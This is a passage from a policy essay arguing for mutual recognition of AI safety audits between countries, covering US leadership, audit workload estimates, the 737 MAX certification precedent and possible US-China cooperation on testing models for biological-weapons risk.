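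The best argument for starting in the United States is that most of the leading developers are there, so a body without American cooperation would have little to inspect. Americans may not object to sharing control. In the survey by Sargent and colleagues, people who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to favour a multinational partnership, even though most respondents also wanted the United States to lead in AI. But support depends on the form of shared control, since only 21% of respondents in Navigator Research's poll included an international organisation among their three choices.

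Mutual recognition would let countries share audits without accepting one another's authority. The British government, for example, could accept that American auditors had examined certain records and run certain tests correctly, and then decide for itself about the model. In return, the United States would accept British work on the same terms. Each side would need the right to send an observer and repeat a sample of the tests.

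Sharing audits could save a lot of scarce experts' time. If five jurisdictions each ran one project the size of Apollo's at each of six developers, the 30 projects would take about 60 person-years. A single shared audit of each developer would take 12 person-years in total, or 20 if each of the other four jurisdictions also repeated one audit a year.

Aviation regulators had long relied heavily on one another's safety certificates, but the 737 MAX showed that they may stop doing so. After the plane's second crash, in March 2019, China grounded it on March 11 and the European Union on March 12, but the FAA waited until March 13. Europe's regulator then did its own review before letting the plane fly again. An AI agreement should likewise let any member immediately stop relying on another's audits if it publishes its reasons.

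A foreign government also can't recognise a procedure it isn't allowed to read. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the US government publish the level of capability or computing power that triggers a review and keep the tests classified. American export controls already work this way for hardware, using public measures such as processor speed.

Recognition between the United States and China would be much harder, because both would worry about spying and because American export controls limit what auditors could share. The two countries could begin by agreeing on how to test for one danger that threatens both, such as AI models helping people make biological weapons. Each would test its own developers and explain its method to the other. Neither would have to trust the other's verdict, but each could check the other's method by running it on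 models that anyone can download and comparing results.
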